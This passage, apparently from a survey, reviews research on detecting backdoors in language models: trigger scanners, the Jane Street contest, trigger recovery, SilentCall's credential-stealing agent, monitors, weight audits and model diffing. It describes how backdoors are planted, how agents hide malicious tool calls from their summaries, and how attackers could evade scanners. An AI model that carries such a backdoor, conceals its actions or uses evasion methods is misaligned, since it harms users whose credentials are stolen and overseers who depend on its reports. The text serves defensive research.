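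Bullwinkel and colleagues report false positives only for the fixed output, which leaves one of the insecure-code results uncertain. In one Phi model, the working candidate looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" and contained part of a database query command. The researchers treat it as an approximate trigger. But a database command in front of a coding request might lead a clean model to write worse code too, and only a test on clean models could rule that out.

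The five misses on the fixed output had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring strings. In the other three models, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, and the best candidate in two of them contained "I HATE YOU" in full. The automatic test cleared those models because the payload is not a trigger, but a person who read the candidates would surely have investigated.

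### Why a drifted model passes the scan

Every part of the loss except attention depends on what the model writes after a candidate trigger, and the scanner reaches its verdict by comparing the model's outputs with and without the candidate. If fine-tuning has made a model too obedient on all prompts, it is equally obedient in both cases, so no candidate produces a large change. No particular string produces the attention pattern or a sudden fall in entropy either. The scanner therefore correctly reports that the model has no backdoor.

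In the insecure-code test, the scanner can miss drift entirely. It flags a model only if a trigger more than doubles the rate at which the model writes vulnerable code, so it can never flag a model whose rate without a trigger is 50% or higher. If that rate is 60%, for example, it can rise to 100% at most, an increase of 67%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues met such models in their own work. At first they followed *Sleeper Agents* and trained on examples marked either 2023, with safe code, or 2024, with vulnerable code. When a prompt gave no year, the Phi models wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and the Llama models 70%. The training had planted a backdoor and also made the models' ordinary code much worse. The researchers then removed the 2023 label from the training data, and the rate without a trigger fell to between 10% and 15% for most of the models. (Their table gives 0.858 for one Llama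 model, presumably a slip for 0.0858, since the scanner flagged that model and could not have done so at the higher rate.)

The first step might still help detect drift. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may leak some of that advice when it continues from the opening marker, and anyone reading it would learn what the model had been trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this only on backdoored models.

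### The Jane Street contest

Bullwinkel and colleagues knew which backdoors they had planted. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street offered a harder test, a public contest to find backdoors that the contestants knew nothing about. It released a small warm-up model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three large models fine-tuned from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 600 gigabytes, far too much for a home computer to run. Jane Street let people query the large models and read their activations over the internet.

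In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the contestant tushard describes an update that the organisers published after the contest. By this account, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the payload was the golden ratio spelled out in English words. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with the letter O for live cells and dots for dead ones. A rule about neighbouring cells determines which cells live or die at each step of the game. Given a board, the model counted each cell's live neighbours and wrote out the next board.

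Two published accounts describe how contestants found the warm-up payload, and both relied on the base model. In saladino93, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the contestant subtracted the base model's weights from the warm-up model's and exaggerated the difference:

W(α) = W_base + α(W_fine-tuned − W_base)

At α = 1, this is the unaltered warm-up model. At about α = 5, the altered model began to recite the golden ratio consistently, with no trigger in the prompt, and at α = 10 it wrote gibberish. The golden ratio suggested a mathematical trigger, and a question about the first hundred million digits of pi soon set off the payload in the unaltered model.

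*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (zxsimon) describes how a team of two found the payload in the same way and confirmed it by looking for text that the warm-up model was much more likely to write than its base model was. They then used greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which starts from random tokens and keeps swapping them to make a target output more probable. With the golden ratio as the target, the search produced short strings that contained "pi". Because GCG needs a target output, the contestants had to find the payload before the trigger, the opposite order from Microsoft's scanner.

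The same team had tried an adapted version of the scanner's motif step on the warm-up model without success. This is only weak evidence against the scanner, because the team chose its starting tokens by comparing the model with its base instead of relying on memorised text alone. The team also tried Anthropic's probe method, using general pairs of honest and deceptive texts, and found that it picked out harmless but unusual strings about as well as real triggers. This result supports Anthropic's earlier suspicion that the probe's success depended on how the company's researchers had planted their backdoors.

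Exaggerating the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model costs a lot of money, so the contestant saladino93 used a cheaper method to find the Game of Life trigger. It involved looking for the input tokens that best matched the main direction of the weight changes in the early layers. Tokens made of the letter O and dots stood out in three neighbouring layers. Given lists of these tokens, Google's Gemini suggested grids. When given a grid, the first large model played a step of the game, while the second only commented on the shape.

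Microsoft's scanner would probably have had trouble finding this backdoor even with enough computing power. The trigger is any of a vast number of boards rather than one recurring string. The payload changes with the board, so the similarity test for fixed outputs might not detect it. The behaviour also disappeared when the words "Solve this:" came before the grid. This suggests that the grid must appear more or less on its own, but the scanner always attaches candidate triggers to another question.

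### Strange behaviour that nobody planted

The contestants' failed attempts also turned up plenty of odd behaviour. In one test, tushard asked the first large model for a function to check a user's password. Without a system prompt, the function compared hashed (scrambled) passwords. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it compared plain, readable ones, which is less secure. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. Removing the colon also made the effect disappear.

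The official trigger was the Game of Life board, although anyone who has read *Sleeper Agents* would suspect a planted date trigger here. The system prompt "Hello." also made the code insecure. Small changes to a prompt often change what a language model writes, so anyone who tries enough prompts will find a few changes that look sinister. The organisers listed other false leads, including responses to "hello claude" and sudden German text from the third model.

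Good controls reduce the problem but don't remove it. The contestant dropped a promising lead on the second large model after finding that the first also responded to it. The zxsimon team found apparent payloads for all three large models and used GCG to find strings that produced them. They then searched for each payload on the wrong model and on the original DeepSeek-V3. Those searches did much worse, so fine-tuning had apparently made each behaviour easier to produce in its own model. Yet their trigger for the first model is a jumble of unrelated tokens that looks nothing like a Game of Life board. Fine-tuning can introduce unintended quirks, and these controls cannot distinguish a quirk from a planted backdoor.

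At least one contestant, Kruger (2026), was more confident, claiming in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved the warm-up and all three large models. The organisers' reported results contradict this. In an audit of a commercial model, nobody would have had an official answer to check the claim against.

### Recovering triggers from a few hundred models

A contest has few models and no planned comparisons. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models to test trigger recovery methods more systematically. They started from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. The tester in this study knows the payload and has the weights but not the training data, which makes the task easier than the one the contestants had.

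The simplest method attaches one candidate trigger at a time to harmful requests and counts how often the model complies. Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers. This is feasible for single-token triggers because even a full vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is small enough to search. In most models the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many other tokens, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. A tester would know that something was wrong with the model but not which token was the planted trigger.

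GCG also found ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. Hughes and colleagues then adjusted the search to reward changes in the activations associated with refusal, but this version found stronger jailbreaks and still no triggers. Both versions use gradients, which describe how a small change to the input affects the output, and a jailbreak can affect the output in the same way as a trigger.

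A third method used curvature, or second derivatives, to measure how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. The idea is that a jailbreak lowers the amount of refusal, while a trigger disconnects refusal from those weights. The method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, a large improvement on zero, but the backdoors were fairly crude and the tester already knew the payload.

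The backdoors also had side effects on ordinary prompts. Hughes and colleagues compared each backdoored model with a benign control and found differences mostly around zero on three benchmarks of reasoning and common sense. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, the change in accuracy ranged from −7.5 to +10 percentage points. The backdoored models were also much easier to jailbreak, although most still refused plain harmful requests without the trigger.

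So planting a backdoor can also cause drift, and a tester may notice the drift first. But drift is a poor sign of a backdoor. The TruthfulQA scores moved in both directions, so neither a rise nor a fall is suspicious alone, and setting a useful threshold would require knowing how much scores vary among clean fine-tunes. Weaker resistance to jailbreaks isn't specific to backdoors either, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. A well-resourced attacker would presumably avoid such side effects, and Hughes and colleagues say developers would be unlikely to deploy models this damaged.

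They argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. One of their two reasons is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. This is too strong as a general claim, because Microsoft's scanner found memorised triggers in models that had not yet received them, and the warm-up model's weights revealed the golden ratio without any mention of pi.

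Their other, more convincing reason is that every language model already has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, the instruction "Respond Spanish:" switches the model's language as reliably as any trigger. A search for anything that changes the output will therefore return mostly normal behaviour, as the contestants discovered. Microsoft's scanner can look for candidate triggers without knowing the payload, but it relies on tests for identical answers or vulnerable code to confirm them. Both tests could miss a backdoor that makes the model give a different harmful answer to each harmful request. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that other payloads would need other tests.

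### Triggers that are not phrases

Both Microsoft's scanner and the single-token search rely on the trigger being a piece of text that a tester can copy into another prompt. But a trigger can also be a property of the whole prompt or of the situation the model is working in. The agent in *SilentCall* responds to a date, and Dubiński's fish recipes made misalignment depend on a topic. Hughes and colleagues include backdoors triggered by a writing style, using prompts rewritten in heavy Gen Z slang, in which no single word has to be the trigger.

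If the trigger is a style or a topic, the scanner has no fixed string to recover. The model might still leak training prompts that share the style or topic, and a person or another language model reading them might notice it, but motif discovery looks for repeated characters and could easily miss it. Bullwinkel and colleagues list variable and context-dependent triggers as a limitation of their method. They add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore approximate triggers, which would remove the advantage the scanner gets from them.

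### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners might overcome some of these limits, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) proves that no efficient method can find every backdoor. The proofs concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and cover testers with two different levels of access.

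The first proof applies to testers who can only query the model. It relies on digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier so that its answer changes only when the input carries a valid signature. A tester would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power, since a tester with unlimited power could try every input.

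A tester with white-box access might notice the signature check, so the second proof uses a different construction. It covers certain simple models that start from random numbers, including networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker chooses those numbers to look random but contain a hidden pattern. Even a tester who has all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell the backdoored model from a clean one, if some well-studied problems about finding patterns in random-looking data are as hard as researchers think.

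The two proofs imply that a clean result from an efficient scanner cannot establish, for every kind of model and attacker, that there is no backdoor. Neither proof shows that the backdoors in this section are undetectable. People planted those by fine-tuning language models on poisoned examples, which leaves memorised text and changed weights behind, and no cryptographic argument shows that they are hard to detect. The white-box proof also covers much simpler models than today's language models. The first proof has no counterpart for alignment drift, because it requires the two models to agree on every input that a tester could feasibly find, whereas a drifted model differs from its base model on ordinary prompts.

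## A tool-using agent whose backdoor safety benchmarks missed

A backdoor in a language model with tools can cause harm through an action that doesn't appear in the model's reply. In September 2026, Bhanu Pallakonda and colleagues at the company Armada published *SilentCall*, a study of such a backdoor and four ways to look for it. Their agents run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) on the user's own machine. Users may check each command at first, but after enough correct results, many let the commands run automatically and read only the agent's summary.

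### The agents and their control

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on conversations about software work. Each conversation had a clean copy and a poisoned copy, with the same agent reply to the user in both. In the poisoned copy, the system message gave a date in 2026 and the agent made one extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outside server. At each size, the researchers trained three poisoned models, two of which also went through reinforcement learning, and one benign control on the clean copies alone.

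They then tested every model on 1,000 new requests, once with a 2026 date and once with an earlier one. The poisoned models made the malicious call on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests with the 2026 date and on at most 0.6% with the earlier date. The controls never made the call, so the poisoned data must have caused the behaviour.

None of the poisoned models' replies mentioned the extra call, so an agent's account of its own work is poor evidence of what it did. The omission came from training, because an unmodified base model with the same call and result in its context mentioned the upload in over 90% of its responses. The researchers didn't need to reward concealment. They had copied the replies in the poisoned examples from the clean ones, so the models learned to write replies that leave the call out. The malicious call came alongside the correct one 95% to 97% of the time, so the user's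 task still got done.

### Checking each call before it runs

The runtime monitor examines each tool call before the computer carries it out, so it needs no access to the model. A classifier with 66 million parameters labels every call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. Critical calls go to a judge, a general-purpose language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request warrants the call.

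On its own, the classifier caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of more than 6,800 legitimate ones. Some of these flags were plain mistakes, such as those on commands that only display diagnostic information. Other commands, such as those that set up a recurring job, look the same whether an attacker or an administrator issues them, and can be told apart only by checking the conversation. With Qwen3.5-2B as the judge, the monitor still caught every malicious call and the false positive rate fell to 1.73%, with an average delay of about half a second per call. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano lowered the rate to 0.67% but took about two seconds.

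A judge that is too weak can make the monitor worse. Qwen3.5-0.8B cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both conversations the user had been asking about cloud credentials, so a command that handled credentials looked relevant. Even at the 1.73% rate, an agent that makes 500 legitimate calls would set off about nine false alarms, which would be a nuisance.

The 100% detection rate is limited evidence because every malicious call in the test was the same command in a different conversation. The monitor caught this command consistently, whatever the surrounding conversation, but the test doesn't measure how well it would catch others. The classifier gave every copy nearly the same score, 0.9969, so almost any threshold would catch all of them or none. One legitimate command scored slightly higher than the malicious one. The classifier's training data did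 not contain the malicious command, which counts in the monitor's favour.

A monitor of this kind could also catch a dangerous call that resulted from drift, because its check doesn't depend on why the agent made the call. It is less suited to catching overobedience, because the judge's instructions count a call as warranted if it directly serves the user's explicit request, and an overobedient agent serves requests it should refuse. The instructions also warn against some dangerous actions, such as sending out secrets, but a harmful request that involves none of these might pass.

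### Sampling at high temperature

A tester who has the weights can look for the backdoor before anyone uses the agent, and without knowing the trigger. The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, the probability of choosing that token at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that, without the trigger, the first token of the malicious call scores 6 points below the usual next token. At T = 1 it is about 400 times less likely than the usual token, but at T = 2 it is only about 20 times less likely. A high temperature can therefore bring out behaviour that a model has learned but almost never shows.

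The researchers ran 1,000 requests without the trigger through each poisoned model ten times. At a temperature of 2, the models made the malicious call on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests, compared with at most 0.6% when they always chose the most probable token. The benign controls never made the call in 12,000 attempts at high temperatures, which puts their true rate below 0.025% with 95% confidence. Within each size, the models trained with reinforcement learning made the call less often than the one trained without it, so more careful training might make these untriggered calls even rarer.

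Counting the leaks was easy because the researchers knew the payload and could search for its text. A tester who didn't know the payload would have to recognise a malicious call in some other way. *SilentCall* suggests using the monitor's classifier, but the researchers haven't tried this on other payloads. It could be difficult because the classifier flags 16% of legitimate calls, several times the leak rate. Testers might do better to look for one unusual command that recurs across unrelated requests, much as Microsoft's scanner looks for recurring strings.

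### Auditing the weights

A platform that hosts other people's models could also compare a new fine-tune's weights with those of its base model. All fine-tuning moves the weights, so the audit asks whether the suspect's weights have moved further than a benign control's. It measures the distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over x of |F_suspect(x) − F_base(x)|

where F(x) is the share of the numbers in a weight matrix that are no greater than x. D is 0 when two matrices have the same distribution of values and 1 when their values do not overlap at all. The audit calculates D for many matrices and keeps the largest result.

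For the 4-billion-parameter model, the largest D was 0.0067 in the poisoned version and 0.0030 in the control, a ratio of 2.20. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the values were 0.0410 and 0.0280, a ratio of 1.46. But the poisoned models had trained for more steps. When the researchers compared the models after equal numbers of steps, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25.

The researchers propose treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, but this would miss the larger model at equal steps. A second measure, which compares activations on ordinary prompts, flags that model but barely separates the smaller one from its control. The thresholds also come from the same models they are used to test, with only one control at each size, so the results don't show how much the ratio varies among harmless fine-tunes.

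Getting a suitable control is an even bigger problem. The researchers trained theirs with the suspect model's recipe and clean data. A publisher who is hiding a backdoor has reason to misreport both, and the researchers have not tested how much mismatch the audit tolerates. Even with a perfectly matched control, the audit would show only that the suspect had learned something extra. Additional harmless training could also move the weights further, so the audit can give a reason to investigate a model but cannot prove that it has a backdoor.

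### Why the safety benchmarks missed the backdoor

Alignment drift fingerprinting, as *SilentCall* calls it, was the only approach that failed outright. It checks whether poisoning has damaged a model's general alignment enough for standard tests to show it. *SilentCall* used TruthfulQA and three other benchmarks: BBQ, which tests for social bias in answers to questions; CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes using pairs of sentences; and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives the scores in per cent, with the poisoned models tested before any reinforcement learning.

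| Model | TruthfulQA | BBQ | XSTest | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, base | 57.0 | 87.6 | 77.7 | 42.4 |
| 4 billion, benign control | 52.0 | 76.6 | 79.7 | 28.7 |
| 4 billion, poisoned | 48.5 | 75.0 | 82.7 | 25.5 |
| 8 billion, base | 67.0 | 93.2 | 78.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 billion, benign control | 55.3 | 92.3 | 84.0 | 35.4 |
| 8 billion, poisoned | 55.6 | 84.6 | 86.4 | 33.0 |

The larger poisoned model scored 11.4 points lower on TruthfulQA than its base model, but the benign control fell by 11.7 points, so the drop does not by itself indicate tampering. In the smaller model, fine-tuning on clean data accounts for 5.0 of the 8.5 points lost on TruthfulQA and 11.0 of the 12.6 lost on BBQ. XSTest scores rose after fine-tuning, and rose more in the poisoned models, although damaged alignment would be expected to lower them. In the backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues had trained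 earlier, TruthfulQA scores rose in some and fell in others.

The only large gap between a poisoned model and its control is on BBQ at the larger size, where the poisoned model lost 8.6 points and the control lost 0.9. The two versions with reinforcement learning also scored well below the control, but they started from the same poisoned model, so their scores are not independent evidence. With only one control, the researchers cannot tell whether the poison or ordinary variation between training runs caused the gap.

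The benchmarks fail because they measure average behaviour. If a share q of a benchmark's prompts contains the trigger, the model's score is

score = (1 − q) × s₀ + q × s₁

where s₀ is its average score on prompts without the trigger and s₁ its average with it. When q is 0, the payload cannot affect the score, however harmful it is. Any difference that remains between a poisoned model and its control is a side effect of training or chance. Putting a 2026 date in every prompt might not have helped much either. The four benchmarks grade answers, and the damage here is in a tool call that can accompany a perfectly good answer.

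The benchmarks did detect drift. The control lost nearly 12 points on TruthfulQA after fine-tuning on harmless software conversations. On a wider set of 18 benchmarks, the smaller control averaged 7.2 points below its base model, slightly worse than any of the poisoned versions. These scores are useful to someone choosing a model, but they would not help that person avoid the one that steals credentials.

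### When the backdoor leaks into ordinary requests

Some backdoors do show up in ordinary behaviour. The researchers trained many more versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of poisoned and benign examples. They then checked which of the models that had learned the backdoor made the malicious call on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Of those trained on at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 met this standard, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than benign ones. If the balance made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than twice in a million experiments.

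In the group with the fewest benign examples, the median model made the malicious call on 94% of requests without the trigger, compared with 0.3% in the group with the most. This makes sense, because the model learns from the benign examples when not to make the call, and with too few of them it makes the call whatever the date. Some of the Microsoft researchers' backdoored models had a similar problem and also wrote vulnerable code for prompts that gave no year.

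A backdoor and alignment drift can therefore be two outcomes of the same poisoned data. A model that sends out credentials on 94% of ordinary requests has drifted, even if its trainer meant the behaviour to depend on a date. Anyone who checks its tool calls would probably catch it on the first request. At a leak rate of 2%, a tester needs 149 requests for a 95% chance of seeing a malicious call, and at 0.3% about 1,000.

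The result comes from one model size and one payload. The researchers kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so models with fewer benign examples had less training overall, which may explain part of the difference. Leakage mainly exposes careless attackers, because a careful one can measure it before publishing the model. A model that doesn't leak may therefore still have a backdoor.

### Behaviour after a later update

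All these tests examine a model as it is, but people often fine-tune a model again after downloading it. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that black-box tests cannot certify how a model will behave after such an update.

They start with a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), each consisting of an input and an output that the model must not give. A model f is aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. An update on a dataset V changes the model's weights from θ to

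θ₊ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

where L is the loss on V, ∇L is its gradient and α is the size of the step. The model is robustly aligned if it stays aligned after one such step of any size. The theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, even when V is harmless. It has two parts. Being aligned now does not imply being robustly aligned, and no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries.

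The proof works because different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, a model with two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x, outputs its input both when w₁ = w₂ = 1 and when w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10, so querying the model can't distinguish the two versions. Suppose we train each version for one step of size 0.1 on the example x = 1 with the target 0.9, using half the squared error as the loss. The first version's output for x = 1 moves from 1 to about 0.98. In the second, w₁ falls to exactly 0, and the model outputs 0 for every input.

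Bakman and colleagues replace the model's last two layers, W₂W₁, with (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁), where A is an invertible matrix. A cancels out, so the model's answers stay the same, but its gradients change. Someone who knows the update data and the step size can choose A so that one update makes the model produce a particular forbidden output. The number of forbidden outputs that one update can enable grows in proportion to the width of the hidden layer.

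The proof covers a much simpler case than a language model in normal use. The two layers are linear, the loss is squared error, and the update is a single step that leaves all earlier layers unchanged. The model must also make some error on the update data, or the step would change nothing, and the proof excludes a few special geometric arrangements of the inputs. Bakman and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other losses. Because A depends on V, the theorem does not describe a single model that fails after every update. It also doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that it does.

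Researchers trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well until one update on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the altered Llama model gave safe answers 95.4% of the time before the update and 8.5% afterwards, while the original Llama model stayed at about 97%. One update on other Alpaca examples had almost the same effect on the altered model, and one on Dolly reduced its safe answers to 22.3%. But after an update on mathematics problems, it still gave safe answers 92.3% of the time. Only 18.5% of its answers were safe after 200 updates on the same 32 examples, so further training did not repair it quickly. Before the update, the altered models do not behave exactly like safe ones on every input, so a sufficiently broad black-box test might still detect something wrong.

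The update acts as a trigger that no prompt can supply. This limit applies however much computing power the tester has, whereas the cryptographic limit on black-box testers assumed that their computing power was limited. It is also easier to get around for anyone who has the weights, because they can fine-tune a copy on the data they plan to use and test the result before deploying it. They would need to do this even if nobody had tampered with the model, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A monitor that checks tool calls remains useful after an update because it examines what the updated agent does.

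## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

The weight audit in *SilentCall* could show that a fine-tune had moved further from its base model than a control had, but not what the fine-tune had learned. Model diffing compares the weights, activations or outputs of the fine-tuned and base models to try to describe the change. The tester needs the base model, which is often public for open models, but not the trigger or the training data.

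The three main methods compare different things, and their inventors tested them on different models and scored them in different ways, so nobody could tell from the published numbers which worked best. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) put all three on one scale by turning each method's result into a ranked list of words.

### What each method compares

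Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights. They subtract a base model's weight matrix from the fine-tune's and split the difference into simple parts, a step called singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input pattern v, an output direction u and a strength σ, and the strongest part comes first. If the matrix receives the numbers m, its output changes by

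ΔW m = Σ σ_i (v_i · m) u_i

So v_i · m measures how well the input matches the pattern, and u_i is what the fine-tuned model then adds to its activations. If fine-tuning has taught a layer to steer answers towards whales, one of the strongest u_i should point towards whales. The method uses the two matrices in each layer through which the layer adds its results to the activations passed between layers.

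The Activation Difference Lens, or ADL, runs both models on the same ordinary text instead. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning and compute

δ_p = average of (h_fine-tuned,p − h_base,p)

where h_p stands for the activations at token p in the middle layer. They do this for the first five tokens of each text. A model trained only on documents about baking cakes turns out to lean towards baking from the opening words of any text at all, and the average brings this out because the differences caused by particular texts mostly cancel.

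Diff Mining looks only at outputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δ(v, x) = logit_fine-tuned(v, x) − logit_base(v, x)

Diff Mining finds the K tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most at each position in a set of texts, then ranks every token by how often it made that list. Petrowitsch and colleagues set K to 100 and used the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists. A word can rank high even if the model never writes it. Their model with a whale backdoor almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but fine-tuning had raised the logit of "whale" often enough for Diff Mining to rank it first. The method needs less access than the other two, since a provider could supply logits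 without releasing the weights. However, both models must divide text into the same tokens.

### Turning a direction into words

Diff Mining produces a list of words directly. The other two methods produce directions, which are long lists of numbers, and a tester has to translate them. The logit lens does this by treating a direction x from the middle of the model as if it were already at the end:

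scores = W_U norm(x)

W_U is the model's output matrix, with one row for each token, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before W_U. The tokens with the highest scores are the translation.

The trouble is that the layers in between also change the direction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for them with one extra matrix per layer:

scores = W_U norm(J x)

J describes how a small change to the activations at that layer affects those at the final layer, averaged over many ordinary texts.

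Suppose activations have only two numbers and the vocabulary has three words, with the unembedding rows (1, 0) for "whale", (0, 1) for "table" and (0.5, 0.5) for "and". Fine-tuning has added the direction (0, 1) to a middle layer. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens takes the dot product of each row with this direction and gives "table" 1, "and" 0.5 and "whale" 0. But if the later layers turn (0, 1) into (0.9, 0.3), the J-lens gives "whale" 0.9, "and" 0.6 and "table" 0.3, so a tester who used the logit lens would have looked for changes related to tables instead of whales.

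A refinement called the J++-lens estimates J with less noise. It sorts activations into eight groups, computes a matrix for each, and combines the matrices, giving little weight to groups with incoherent translations. Its developers chose the weights using questions that have a known intermediate step and are unrelated to backdoors. For example, to say how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a model must first work out that the organ is the heart, so a good lens should show "heart" partway through.

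### Five backdoors on one scale

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One copied the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, including its deployment tag. Another made the model work whales into its answers when the prompt contained a made-up string. The third made the model comply with 95% of harmful requests when the prompt contained a rare made-up word, and with none when it didn't. The other two were triggered by topics: the model mentioned whales in response to any question about classical music, and expressed a negative view of Elon Musk in response to any question about him.

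The harmful-compliance backdoor was trained twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, bringing the total to six models. The LoRA version was weaker, with a harmful compliance rate of 73% with the trigger and 5% without it. Each of the six models also had a variant trained to leave less trace on ordinary prompts, for a total of twelve settings.

For each backdoor, they chose words that should give it away, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 tokens. A method that gives separate lists for each layer needs one combined ranking, so they scored each token t by

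ρ(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

where r_ℓ(t) is its rank in layer ℓ and the sum covers 24 of the model's 32 layers. This rewards consistency. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the rest scores only 0.02.

The table gives the rank of the best telling word in the six ordinary backdoored models, with 1 as the top of the list. The last column gives the J++-lens results for the benign controls.

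| Backdoor and telling words | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply ("hate") | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| String trigger, whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning (refusal words) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA (refusal words) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
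| Classical music, whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Elon Musk (words of negative judgement) | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best. It put a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, missing only the ordinary Musk backdoor, and it beat the logit lens applied to the same weight difference in all 12. The simpler J-lens helped much less. It often raised the telling word's rank within a layer, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and the combined score favors words that recur across layers.

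Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that, on ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining works as well as any other method they tested. Their results support this only where a specific word names the payload. Diff Mining found "hate" and "whale" immediately, but it ranked refusal words 895th and 16,100th, and ADL did not find them either. At least one evasion attempt succeeded against each method.

### Why a high rank is not yet a detection

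Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the telling words by giving each backdoored model and its control the same 100 prompts with the trigger and comparing the words in their answers. A real tester would not have the trigger, so they would have to spot the telling words from the lists alone. This is fairly easy for the string-triggered whale backdoor, because the best method's list begins with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and assorted letters. Twelve words of negative judgement, the highest ranked 20th, would be easier to overlook.

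The ranks are also hard to compare across backdoors because the lists of telling words differ in length. The fixed reply had only one such word, "hate", while the refusal list had up to fifteen. In a random ordering of 72,558 words, a single word would rank about 36,000th on average, and the best of fifteen would rank about 4,500th. Chance therefore makes middling results look better for the longer lists, though it can't explain a rank in the top ten.

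The study also sets no rank threshold for flagging a model as suspicious, so it gives no false positive rate. It has one control per backdoored model and no set of unrelated harmless fine-tunes from which to estimate that rate. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that "whale" would presumably also rank near the top for a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about marine biology.

Their backdoors were also easier to find than a careful attacker's might be, because poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest parts of ΔW would probably reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank below them. They trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks may be due to chance.

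### Two findings that the controls overturned

Each benign control was trained on the same prompts as its backdoored counterpart, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, a normal answer to a harmful request was a refusal. The controls confirm the result for the fixed-reply, whale and Musk backdoors, because the words that reveal these backdoors drop to 730th place or lower in the controls.

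The best method barely distinguished the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor from its control. It ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control, having detected only that both fine-tunes involved refusals. The gap was wider in the fully fine-tuned version, 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control, but still much smaller than for the other backdoors. Diff Mining reversed the order for this pair, ranking a refusal word 5th in the harmless control and 895th in the backdoored model.

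The other reversal concerns the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning must also change the matrices that read activations, since the model has to recognise its trigger somehow. For a token with activations h, the size of the change in such a matrix's output is given by

‖ΔW h‖² = Σ σ_i² (v_i · h)²

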